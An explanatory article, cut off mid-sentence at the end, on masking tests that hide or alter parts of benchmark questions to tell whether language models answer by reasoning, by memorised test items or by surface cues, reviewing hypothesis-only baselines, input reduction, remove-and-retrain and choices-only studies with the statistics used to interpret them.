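# Masking tests of language models: what answers to incomplete or corrupted benchmark questions show about reasoning, memorisation and surface cues

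## What a masking test measures

A masking test is a way to find out how a language model arrives at its answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers hide or delete part of each question and compare the model's accuracy on the incomplete and full versions. A benchmark score alone does not show whether a model worked out the answers, had seen the questions in training, or relied on patterns in how people wrote the answer options. The method in its present form dates from 2018, when researchers tried it on pairs of sentences. They have since used it on mathematics problems, medical examinations and questions about images.

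Hiding part of a question can mean quite different things, though. Here is a short question in full:

> A shop sells red pencils at 3 dollars each. Maya buys 4 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?
> (A) 5 dollars (B) 8 dollars (C) 11 dollars (D) 14 dollars

The right answer is B. Below are three altered versions with the same four options.

| Alteration | Text of the question | Can a solver still work it out? |
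|---|---|---|
| Redundant word hidden | A shop sells ____ pencils at 3 dollars each. Maya buys 4 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? | Yes |
| Necessary fact hidden | A shop sells red pencils at 3 dollars each. Maya buys ____ pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? | No |
| Words renamed | A blick sells red dorps at 3 dollars each. Maya buys 4 dorps and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? | Yes |

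A competent solver can still answer the question without the word "red", but not without the number of pencils, because five, four, three and two pencils lead to A, B, C and D respectively. The best reply is then abstention, which means declining to answer because the question lacks needed information. A solver who has to choose anyway will be right 25% of the time on average, which is the chance level. The renamed version is a corrupted input, meaning that its words have changed but its content has not, so the arithmetic is the same. But the model has seldom or never seen the new words in training, and researchers call this mismatch between training and test inputs a distribution shift.

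### Surface cues, memorisation and reasoning

A model that picks B may have followed a surface cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in a dataset but is not what the question is meant to test. For example, the question-writers may have tended to put the correct value near the middle of the range. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such decision rules "shortcuts", which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes cases from sentence-pair tasks, where words such as "not" and the phrase "will not" could account for most of the performance of models like BERT, an early language model. This is also known by an older name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to perform simple intellectual tasks but was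 responding to its handler's involuntary signals.

The model may instead have memorised the question. Memorisation here means recalling a specific test item or its answer from training data. It requires contamination, which is the presence of test items in that data.

Alternatively, the model may have reasoned. Reasoning has no settled definition, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) usefully defines it as a search that runs from the concepts in the question to the answer through intermediate steps, where the result of each step determines what to do next and when to stop. In the pencil question, the steps are 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8.

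These categories are hard to separate cleanly. Nwadike and colleagues place a further category, "comprehension", between memorisation and reasoning. Their example asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the link between "people" and the option "populated areas" is enough to answer it. Whether such a link counts as a surface cue depends on the purpose of the question, since a test of everyday knowledge should reward it but a test of deduction should not. Memorisation is also ambiguous. Their example of it asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof (an appeal to ignorance). A model could have learned that term from any logic textbook, but memorisation makes a benchmark score suspect only if the model has seen the item itself.

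A single answer can also draw on reasoning, memorisation and surface cues at once. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 write out their steps while decoding words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, as expected from error-prone reasoning. It also jumped at a shift of 13, a cipher common on internet forums and so in training data. Accuracy also depended on how likely the hidden word was. For GPT-4, changing only the probability of the correct output moved accuracy from 26% to 70%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, scored each token (a word or part of a word) in a written chain of reasoning by how often it had occurred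 with its context in the training corpus. They attributed up to 67% of the wrong tokens to memorised local patterns.

Training can increase memorisation and improve reasoning at the same time. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave two models further training on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. As the models memorised many of the training puzzles, they also improved on puzzles they had never seen.

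On ordinary benchmarks, it is harder to isolate how much of a model's accuracy comes from memorisation. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the accuracy of twelve models on medical questions that each model could reconstruct and on those it could not. Accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the reconstructable questions in multiple-choice form, and 14.5 points higher without the options. Part of that gap may arise because the questions a model can reconstruct also concern more common facts. The questions that only the larger model of a pair could answer were less familiar to it, which memorisation would not explain.

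### Two arguments with opposite assumptions

Researchers draw conclusions from masking tests by two standard arguments. The argument from success runs:

1. The masked question lacks information that a solver needs in order to work out the answer.
2. The model answers it correctly anyway, more often than chance.
3. So the model got the answer from something improper, either memory of the item or a surface cue.

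The argument from failure runs:

1. The masked or altered question still contains everything a solver needs.
2. The model answered the full question correctly and now fails.
3. So its earlier answer relied on what the researchers removed or changed, and the model had not really solved the problem.

*LogitTrace* (2025), a paper on detecting contamination, describes a model that solved a problem in its original wording, then in a rephrased wording, then from a minimal set of keywords, from which it also produced a full worked explanation. The paper treats this success as a sign of direct recall. That follows only if the keywords were too few to define the problem. Someone who had never seen the question about Maya could reconstruct and solve it from "pencils, 3 dollars each, buys 4, pays 20, change".

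Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) make the argument from failure in *None of the Others*. They replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A solver who can rule out the remaining options can still answer correctly. Across the models tested, accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, fell by 57% on average, and they took this as evidence that models rely on recall. They also note that "none of the others" is usually a wrong option in ordinary tests, so some of the fall may be because models habitually avoid it.

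The argument from success therefore needs the mask to remove necessary information, while the argument from failure needs the mask to leave that information in place, so no masked question can support both. If the mask covers the 4, a wrong answer is no evidence against the model, since even a perfect reasoner forced to choose would be wrong three times in four. A right answer is no evidence of memorisation or reliance on surface cues if the mask covers only "red". When a test hides words at random at some masking rate (the share of maskable words hidden), some items lose a "red" and others lose a "4". The average score over that mixture supports neither argument until someone separates the two kinds of item. And if a researcher would have read either a high or a low score as memorisation, neither result could have counted against that conclusion.

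Even when the mask is well chosen, a model that can answer from a fragment does not necessarily rely on that fragment when it has the whole question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on sentence pairs. They picked items that a simple model could get right from superficial features, mostly from one part of the input alone, then rewrote the other part so that the correct label changed. A model trained on full inputs gave the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% of the time for the eighth. They call a high partial-input baseline, meaning high accuracy when a required part of the input is missing, an "agnostic warning sign".

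A low partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of surface cues either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence. The answer could be read from the two code words together, but a single code word carried no information about it. A model that saw only one sentence therefore had to guess, even though a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding them.

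A model can fail an altered question for reasons that have little to do with memory. When Xie and colleagues reversed the roles in their puzzles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, their trained models solved almost none of them. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregarded the changed rule. The argument from failure would instead point to memorised puzzles, because the altered puzzles were still solvable.

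### Drop, retention and chance

Write F for accuracy on the full questions, M for accuracy on the masked ones and c for the chance level. Three quantities describe the result:

- masking drop = F − M
- retention ratio = M / F
- chance-corrected retention = (M − c) / (F − c)

Suppose a model scores 80% on full four-option questions and 50% on masked ones. The masking drop is 30 points, and the retention ratio is 50 / 80 = 62.5%. This ratio overstates how much of its performance the model kept, because blind guessing would score 25% on either version. The model scored 55 points above chance on the full questions and 25 points above chance on the masked ones, so its chance-corrected retention is 25 / 55, or about 45%.

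The correction assumes that a model either answers a question correctly without guessing or guesses evenly among the four options. To score 80% on the full questions, it must answer 73.3% of them without guessing and guess a quarter of the rest correctly; to score 50% on the masked questions, it must answer 33.3% of them without guessing. Dividing 33.3 by 73.3 gives 45% again. Each of these shares is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which Sánchez Salido and colleagues report as Cohen's kappa, a standard coefficient on which random guessing scores zero.

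They also warn against taking percentages of kappa, because its scale extends below zero, and chance-corrected retention is a ratio of two kappas. The warning matters when scores are low. In their results, GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU questions. Its retention ratio is 14%, but its chance-corrected retention is −39%, which cannot sensibly be read as a share kept. The negative figure does show that the model was avoiding the right option. The corrected ratio is also unstable when F is close to chance, because the denominator is then tiny. For models well above chance on full questions, it is the better measure, provided that the two raw accuracies are reported with it.

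If B is correct in 40% of the items, a model that always answers B scores 40%, so 40% is a fairer value for c than 25%. Retention in the example then falls to 10 / 40, or 25%. A mask can also leave enough information to eliminate options. If option C in the pencil question were 12 dollars, no whole number of pencils would produce it, so a careful solver without the 4 would rule it out, guess among the other three and be right a third of the time.

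### Item-by-item comparison and sample size

The average scores on the full and masked versions don't show how the answers to individual questions changed. Each item falls into one of four groups: right on both versions, right only in full, right only when masked, or wrong on both. The masking drop depends only on the difference between the number of items right only in full and the number right only when masked, so very different results can produce the same scores of 80% and 50%. The table gives three possibilities for 100 items, with the 95% margin of error on the 30-point drop for each.

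| Relation between full and masked answers | Right on both | Right only in full | Right only when masked | Wrong on both | Margin on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only ever destroys right answers | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | ±9 points |
| The two sets of answers are unrelated | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | ±13 points |
| Masking also repairs many wrong answers | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | ±15 points |

The argument from failure applies to items the model answers correctly only when they are shown in full, provided the masked versions are still solvable. Xie and colleagues base their memorisation score on this group. The score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change. Items answered correctly only when masked are also worth checking, because the model may have guessed luckily or the hidden words may have been misleading it.

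In current models, average accuracy can change little while accuracy on some questions changes a lot. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long stretches of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, without masking the questions themselves. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks. Mistral-Large-3's average on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 3 points, but its accuracy fell by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and rose on others. Models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice, so Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and subtracted the variation they would expect from repetition alone. A masking test needs the same control before anyone interprets a changed answer to a particular question.

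The margins come from standard formulas, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out for language models. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If the full score is fixed at 80%, that interval corresponds to chance-corrected retention of 27% to 64%. Reducing the margin from about 10 points to 5 requires nearly 400 questions.

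When two scores come from the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the error in their difference from the item-by-item differences. This pairing usually shrinks the margin of error, because hard questions tend to be hard in both versions. It does so in the first row of the table but widens the margin in the last row.

Even a ten-point margin is slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which also give sensible margins when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, cases where the usual formula gives a margin of zero. Masking the same 100 questions in five different ways and counting 500 results doesn't help much either, because results from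 related questions are not independent. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

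## Early experiments that deleted part of the input

The first masking tests of this kind used much smaller models than today's chatbots. In 2018 researchers worked mostly with classifiers that counted words and with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. By 2020 they were also testing BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained each model on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so the model could learn that dataset's quirks directly. Large language models (LLMs) usually answer benchmark questions without such training, which limits how far these early results apply to them.

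### Sentence pairs without the first sentence

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The two largest datasets were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For both, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. SNLI's premises were photo captions. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for them.

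In natural language inference datasets, the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should give no clue to it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most frequent label scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

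Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. They took the idea partly from a story-completion test on which a classifier had achieved the best score at the time using only the writing style of the two possible endings. Their model, a recurrent network called InferSent modified to read only the hypothesis, beat the majority baseline on six of the ten.

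| Dataset | Origin of the hypothesis | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote it to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote it to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
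| JOCI | Automatic text generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | One word of the premise swapped for another | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | A pronoun in the premise replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from the premise | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing sentences altered by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gap was widest on SNLI, and the workers' writing habits explain much of it. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction, since negation is a quick way to contradict a caption. So was "sleeping", because a sleeping person is not doing what the caption describes, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with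 "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the premise could not confirm, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". These additions made neutral hypotheses longer. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment described them as "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis added a purpose, catching a stick.

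Poliak and colleagues measured how well a single word predicts a label by dividing its occurrences under that label by its total occurrences. In SNLI, the ratio for contradiction was 1.00 for "Nobody" (52 occurrences) and 0.88 for "sleeping" (108 occurrences). In MPE, where the classifier gained nothing, the most predictive words were much less tied to one label. Even in SNLI, individual words were too rare to account for the score by themselves, so the classifiers had to combine many weak cues.

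Datasets not written by hand contained other cues. In FN+, swapping in the wrong word often produced ungrammatical text, such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the sentences the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model could therefore get many answers right by detecting bad grammar.

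In SPR, by contrast, many hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. A reader can accept this of "experts" and reject it of "the campaign" without seeing the premise. The model scored 94% on these items, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 76%. Poliak and colleagues attribute this result to background knowledge, which they consider a different kind of bias from a quirk of wording. The argument from success therefore does not apply to these items.

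DPR has the opposite problem. One of its hypotheses is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". Anyone who knows that owners, not dogs, fear thieves can reject it without seeing the premise, yet the classifier did no better than the majority baseline on DPR. This shows only that this classifier found no pattern it could use. A model with more world knowledge might do well on the same sentences.

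### Cues present and cues used

These experiments trained and tested a new classifier on hypotheses alone. They show that a dataset contains a cue, but not whether a model trained on complete pairs uses it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues labelled each test item "Easy" if fastText had classified it correctly from the hypothesis and "Hard" if it had not. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy items of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

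The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because Easy items may also be easier to reason about. For example, "animal" does follow from "dog". The Hard score is evidence against the conclusion, because fastText got every Hard item wrong, so a model that only followed the same cues would have scored zero on them.

Deleting the Easy items does not produce a clean dataset either. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels rather than eliminating them.

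A hypothesis-only test can also miss some cues. Feng and colleagues, whose artificial dataset hid each label in a pair of code words, looked for a natural equivalent in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the classifier had previously got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". With that noun, the classifier correctly chose contradiction, and the most similar training examples were captions of children smiling at cameras.

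Feng and colleagues count this as a surface cue because they consider the noun useless to a person. That is debatable, since a person told only that a photo caption mentions a camera might well guess that the boy is smiling. Either way, a test that removes the whole premise could not have found the pattern. Datasets that use partial-input classifiers to screen out bad items have the same weakness. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test, were selected so that such classifiers could not spot them, but BERT then solved the dataset easily when it saw the full input.

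A more direct way to check whether a model uses cues in the hypothesis is to train it on complete pairs and remove the premise only during testing. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this on MultiNLI. BERT scored 35.5%, XLNet 35.4% and RoBERTa 35.2%, against a majority baseline of 35.4%. One of two older recurrent networks reached 45.2%. The paper interprets the low scores as a sign that the newer models were not exploiting cues in the hypothesis. But a model would also score about 35% if removing the premise made it give nearly every item the same label, and it might still follow the cues when a premise is present.

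Srikanth and Rudinger avoided this difficulty by rewriting the premises, so the model still saw both sentences. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis described her riding it in a desert. They rewrote the premise so that she was riding the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment without changing the hypothesis. A model following cues in the hypothesis would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new label for 90% of the items changed in this way.

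The only weak result was 42%, for changes from neutral to entailment. That group had just 50 items, giving a margin of error of about 14 points, but the result is still far below the others. The model may have kept its first answer in those cases because of cues in the hypothesis. Overall, RoBERTa used the premise on most of the rewritten items, even though a version trained on hypotheses alone scored 70% on SNLI.

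Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined the same question on 19 LLM benchmarks, covering subjects that included legal, causal and spatial reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on features of the full questions, such as word counts, counts of adjacent word pairs and readability measures, which leave out most of a question's meaning. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers' agreement with the correct answers exceeded a Cohen's kappa of 0.2, a conventional threshold for small but detectable agreement. Kappa was above 0.6 on a benchmark about corporate lobbying and another about spatial relations.

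They then compared the accuracy of 44 LLMs on the questions the classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did slightly better on the first group, the predictable questions, but after a correction for testing eleven model families the lowest p-value was 0.059. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and point out that the predictable questions may simply be easier. The classifiers had also trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, which LLMs normally do not. An LLM could learn the same patterns only if its training data included such examples or similar ones. The study is therefore much better evidence that these benchmarks contain cues than that LLMs use them.

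### Input reduction

*Input reduction* searches each item for words that can be deleted without changing the model's answer, whereas removing the premise deletes the same part of every item. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) measured a word's importance by how much the model's confidence in its answer fell when the word was removed. They deleted the least important word, recalculated, and repeated this for as long as the answer stayed the same. They also tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest possible remnants.

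They applied the method to three tasks, using a different model for each, none of them an LLM. In SQuAD, a reading test, and VQA, a set of questions about images, they shortened the question and kept the passage or image. In SNLI, they shortened the hypothesis and kept the premise.

One SQuAD question asks, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" from the passage with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, reduction left just over two words of each question in SQuAD and VQA, and one or two words of each hypothesis in SNLI.

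To check whether the remaining words still meant something, Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 items per task that the model had answered correctly. The model gave the same answers to the reduced versions, so its accuracy was 100% on both.

| Task | Human score on the original | Human score on the remnant |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
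| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The workers also compared the remnants with fragments of the same length made by deleting words at random. On SQuAD they preferred the remnant only 54% of the time, so the words that supposedly mattered most to the model looked almost random to people.

The argument from success doesn't apply here. The model answered correctly from the word "did", which lacks the information needed to answer the question, but this doesn't show that it remembered the item or used a surface cue. The procedure keeps only shortened questions that the model still answers the same way, so it doesn't measure how often the model would be right on an arbitrary one-word question. The models also had to give some answer, since they had no way to abstain.

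Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewarded the models for being confident on proper questions but never taught them to be unsure about nonsense. In one example, the passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure removed "Broncos" first because it was rated the least important word to the model's prediction. Without it, the question was unanswerable, but the model's confidence stayed at about 90%.

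To test the explanation, the researchers gave the models further training that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed, but the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. Human scores on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 32 to 52. Further training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

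Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave 150 SNLI remnants found with one model to a model of a different design, the second model chose the same label as the first 81% of the time. Two models that were simply overconfident would have less reason to agree on a label. They could agree because both learned the same cues from SNLI, particularly as a word like "sleeping" can be both a remnant and a cue to the label.

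### The distribution-shift objection

Deleting words or pixels removes information, but it also produces an input unlike anything the model saw in training, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%.

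Hooker and colleagues then replaced 90% of the pixels in the training images too and trained new classifiers of the same design from scratch. These scored 63.5% on the damaged test images, only 13 points below the original classifier's score on intact photos. The original classifier had lost 76 points on the damaged images. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects must therefore have survived. This procedure, called remove-and-retrain, was designed to check methods meant to identify the important parts of an input. If such a method is right, a retrained model should do badly without those parts.

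Retraining controls for the strangeness of the input, but it also means testing a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment on artificial data shows why this matters. The data had sixteen numerical inputs, only four of which determined the answer. When they deleted the other twelve first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve were gone. They considered this a success for retraining because the twelve inputs were uninformative.

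However, the formula behind the data allows another reading. All sixteen inputs share a disturbance that obscures the signal. A model fitted to all of them can use the twelve "uninformative" inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Such a model depends on those inputs, and its accuracy falls when they are removed because the subtraction no longer works. The retrained model learns to do the subtraction with the remaining four. Retraining shows that the task can be solved without the twelve inputs, but it does not reveal that the original model used them.

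Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a related argument against Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a single trained model does worse after part of its input is replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. In their view, asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

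They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. Suppose researchers train BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then test it by replacing a word with a special mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the model didn't learn from it how to respond to the symbol. Its response depends largely on the random numbers it started from and on its designers' settings, so the result will mislead people who read it as evidence of what the model has learned.

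They tested BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They removed the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways, including cutting them out, replacing them with the mask symbol and replacing their internal representation with zeros. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 10.5 points lower with zeros than with the mask symbol. Both methods hid the same words, so the loss of those words cannot explain the difference.

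As a remedy, they trained models on both the original examples and copies with most of the tokens removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on ordinary test items and rose by as much as 22.9 points on masked ones. The training also nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. Unlike remove-and-retrain, the method produces one model that can handle full and masked inputs, so researchers can compare its answers to both. That model still differs from the one ordinary training would have produced. Because the masked copies keep their original labels, the training also rewards a model for guessing the answer from fragments, which is how the hypothesis-only classifiers learned their cues.

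Unfamiliar input can also make a model look better at coping with missing words. Hase and colleagues searched SNLI items for small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence in its answer, much as input reduction does. On average, keeping only the best set did not lower the confidence of ordinary models, but it lowered that of the models trained on masked copies by 14 points. Some of the confidence that Feng and colleagues saw on nonsensical remnants was probably also due to unfamiliar input. This effect may therefore lead random deletion to overstate how much a model needs the missing words, and deliberate searches to understate it.

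The objection also explains why the two premise-free tests on MultiNLI gave such different results. FastText, trained on hypotheses alone, scored 54%, while BERT, trained on complete pairs, scored 35.5%. The fastText experiment was in effect remove-and-retrain with the premise removed, so it measured how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. The BERT experiment tested the model of interest, but on a kind of input it had not been trained on.

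Remove-and-retrain has since become a common way to compare explanation methods, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the resulting scores and recommends more caution in using them to rank methods.

Outside researchers generally cannot retrain commercial LLMs on masked questions. They can still follow Hase and colleagues by comparing accuracy when the same words are replaced with a blank, replaced with a placeholder, or deleted. If accuracy differs between these methods, part of the drop under masking comes from the form of the mask. LLMs have probably seen many fill-in-the-blank exercises, so a blank may disrupt them less than it disrupted a classifier trained only on complete sentences, but this also needs to be measured.

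Researchers can also hide only redundant words at the same masking rate. If a model fails the pencil question when "red" is blank, the gap itself is the more likely cause, because the model didn't need that word to answer. Researchers can avoid the gap altogether by changing a necessary fact instead of deleting it, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their rewritten premises.

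## Multiple-choice questions without the question

A choices-only test removes the whole question and leaves the model only the answer options, whereas removing the premise from a sentence pair still leaves it one of the two sentences. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran a choices-only test on LLMs in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They put 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt, each made up of four options and the correct letter, and asked for the correct letter for a new set of options. The early studies had instead trained a classifier on thousands of labelled examples.

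The experiments used ARC, which contains school science questions, MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, so hiding the "question" means hiding the description. The models were Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2, all older open models. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. Larger models tended to do better, and within the Llama 2 family accuracy rose with each increase in size.

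The HellaSwag result probably arises because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of an ending may reveal whether it is correct. Balepur and colleagues trained T5, an older model, on the HellaSwag options alone, and it reached 72.1%. The same training on ARC left T5 close to the majority baseline. They infer that the LLMs succeeded on ARC through general knowledge, not statistical patterns in the dataset. That is plausible, though T5 may have missed a pattern.

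### Three possible explanations

To test for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but made the options useless. They put the correct answer in all four slots, left the four slots empty, or left the options out altogether. The model still had to give the letter of the correct answer, which it could get only by guessing or from having seen the item in training. Accuracy exceeded the majority baseline only once, and only slightly. The researchers report no evidence that memorisation alone explains the choices-only scores.

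This test detects only memory of the correct answer's letter. A model that remembered the text of the right answer but not its position would fail all three versions, even though it could still pick that text out of a list. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts would also fail to detect a model trained on test items with the options shuffled. A control set of comparable questions published after the model's training data was collected would cover both cases, but the study did not include one.

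The researchers next looked for cues in the options. An option can look right on its own, for instance by avoiding words like "always", or it can stand out from the others, like one even number among three odd ones. To separate these two kinds of cue, the researchers showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the answers into a score comparable with four-way accuracy. The model scored 1 if it marked only the right option true, 0.5 if it marked the right option and one other true, 0.25 if it marked all four false, and 0 if it marked only wrong options true.

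On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when shown one option at a time than when shown all four together, so comparing options seems to have helped them. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 did better with all four endings and no description than with the description and one ending at a time, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with isolated endings, perhaps because they had trouble processing four long endings in one prompt.

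But the conversion probably understates how much a model can infer from a single option. Suppose a model gives the right option a 45% chance of being true and each of the others 30%. It rejects all four and scores 0.25, although it would have chosen the right answer if it had compared those probabilities. When the researchers had Llama 2 always give its most probable reply instead of sampling, its score on isolated options rose on all three benchmarks, but these higher scores still did not fully account for the choices-only result.

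The last explanation was that models work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the four options, then had it answer that question. Accuracy was about the same as with the plain choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three of the four models on HellaSwag. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written.

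The researchers also checked Llama 2's invented questions on ARC by hand. In 43 of the cases they checked, the invented question had an answer among the options and the model picked the correct one; 42% of these questions had the same meaning as the original. In a separate sample of 100, a person with access to Google answered the invented questions in the model's place. They scored 100% on the 28 that matched the original, and the reported scores for the other 72 average 23%, no better than guessing. Nearly all the benefit of inventing a question therefore came from cases where the model had recovered the original.

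But the plain choices-only prompt and the two-step procedure often succeeded on different items. Agreement between them (Cohen's kappa) averaged only 0.32. Recovering the question is probably one of several things the models do when they see only the options.

### Reconstruction as shortcut or reasoning

A reader who sees only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, and who remembers some school science, will notice that trees are the only resource people can regrow and guess that the question was about renewable resources. Aluminium also stands out, as the only metal. But someone testing knowledge of metals would have less reason to list both oil and coal, so trees are the better guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, print a model's written reasoning that considers the same two possible questions and settles on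 trees.

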